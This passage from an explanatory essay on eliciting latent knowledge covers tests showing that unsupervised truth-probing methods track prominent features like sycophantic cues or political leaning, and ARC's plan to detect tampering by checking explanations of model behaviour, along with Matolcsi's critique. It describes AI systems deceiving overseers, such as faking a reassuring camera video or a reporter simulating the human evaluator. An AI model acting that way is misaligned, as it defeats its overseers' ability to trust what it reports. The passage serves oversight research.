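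In the first set of tests, a feature other than truth stood out. The researchers gave a model two solutions to a maths problem and added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, which suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on how prominent the feature is to the model. In another test, the prompt asked which statements by politicians and others were factually correct. Nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

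The cases that matter may also be rare. Developers who want to detect malicious computer commands, for example, will mostly have harmless examples. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on number comparisons, which did not use these examples, scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

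The researchers also mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. A share of about 50 per cent means the method was similarly confident about both. Every method without access to the correct labels stayed below 60 per cent, even though some were good at the maths.

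Combining several probes, or adding labels from the easy task to an unsupervised method, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their datasets are unrealistic. They also did not test methods that retrain the whole model, so ICM followed by training might do better than the related method they tested, which takes less compute.

They worry most that developers would not notice such failures. If developers used one of these methods to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss, they would have no correct answers to test the method against. In the example of the 100 plans, they might believe they had recovered half of *Z* and expect 3.07, but get only 2.05.

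### The search for a worst-case solution

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a method that would work no matter how prominent the truth was. In 2021, Christiano estimated a 50 per cent chance that such a method exists and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture.

A year later the centre had a new plan. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), which Christiano wrote, divides it into three challenges:

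1. define what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, using arguments that make a conclusion probable without strictly proving it;
2. find sufficiently specific explanations of important behaviours;
3. check whether the model behaved as it did in a particular case because of a given explanation.

In the SmartVault, developers would look for an explanation of why the predictor expects to see a diamond in ordinary cases. When the system proposed a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounted for the reassuring video. If the video looked normal only because of a screen in front of the camera, the usual explanation would not account for it. This method would not require training a reporter on human answers, so no reporter would learn to simulate the human evaluator. It might still give false alarms, because a harmless change such as a better camera could also alter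 the explanation. Rejecting good plans for that reason would be another cost.

Christiano considered all three steps very difficult, but he expected significant progress on the agenda within six months. He had some intuition for why the first and third steps should be possible. He had no simple argument that the second, finding the explanations efficiently, was possible, and he called it the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

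This was still a problem in 2025, when David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC for a little over a year as a theoretical researcher, described in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of its plans. A procedure that looks for explanations has limited computation and has to decide what to use it on. ARC's idea was to measure the quality of an explanation in a way that reflects how important each thing is to explain, and to let the procedure build the explanation piece by piece. Matolcsi argues that explaining anything interesting depends on allocating this computation well, that doing so seems extremely hard, and that nobody at ARC knew how.

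The difficulty affects competitiveness. The vault's predictor has to track the lighting, the dust on the lens and the robber's clothes as well as the diamond. A procedure that focused on the wrong details could miss the tampering, and one that explained everything might need too much computation to be competitive.

An ARC researcher replied that Matolcsi's posts described the plan and the usual objections to it well, but personally thought the best case for the research did not come from that plan.

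Several years without a solution should lower Christiano's estimate of 50 per cent, but perhaps not by much. If any existing solution had a 30 per cent chance of being found by now, the estimate falls to 41 per cent. If the chance was 10 per cent, it falls to 47 per cent. The impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues do not rule out a solution, because ARC's plan depends on how the system works inside. Matolcsi's criticism is stronger evidence against that plan, because he worked on it and found the greatest difficulty in the step that Christiano had already singled out.
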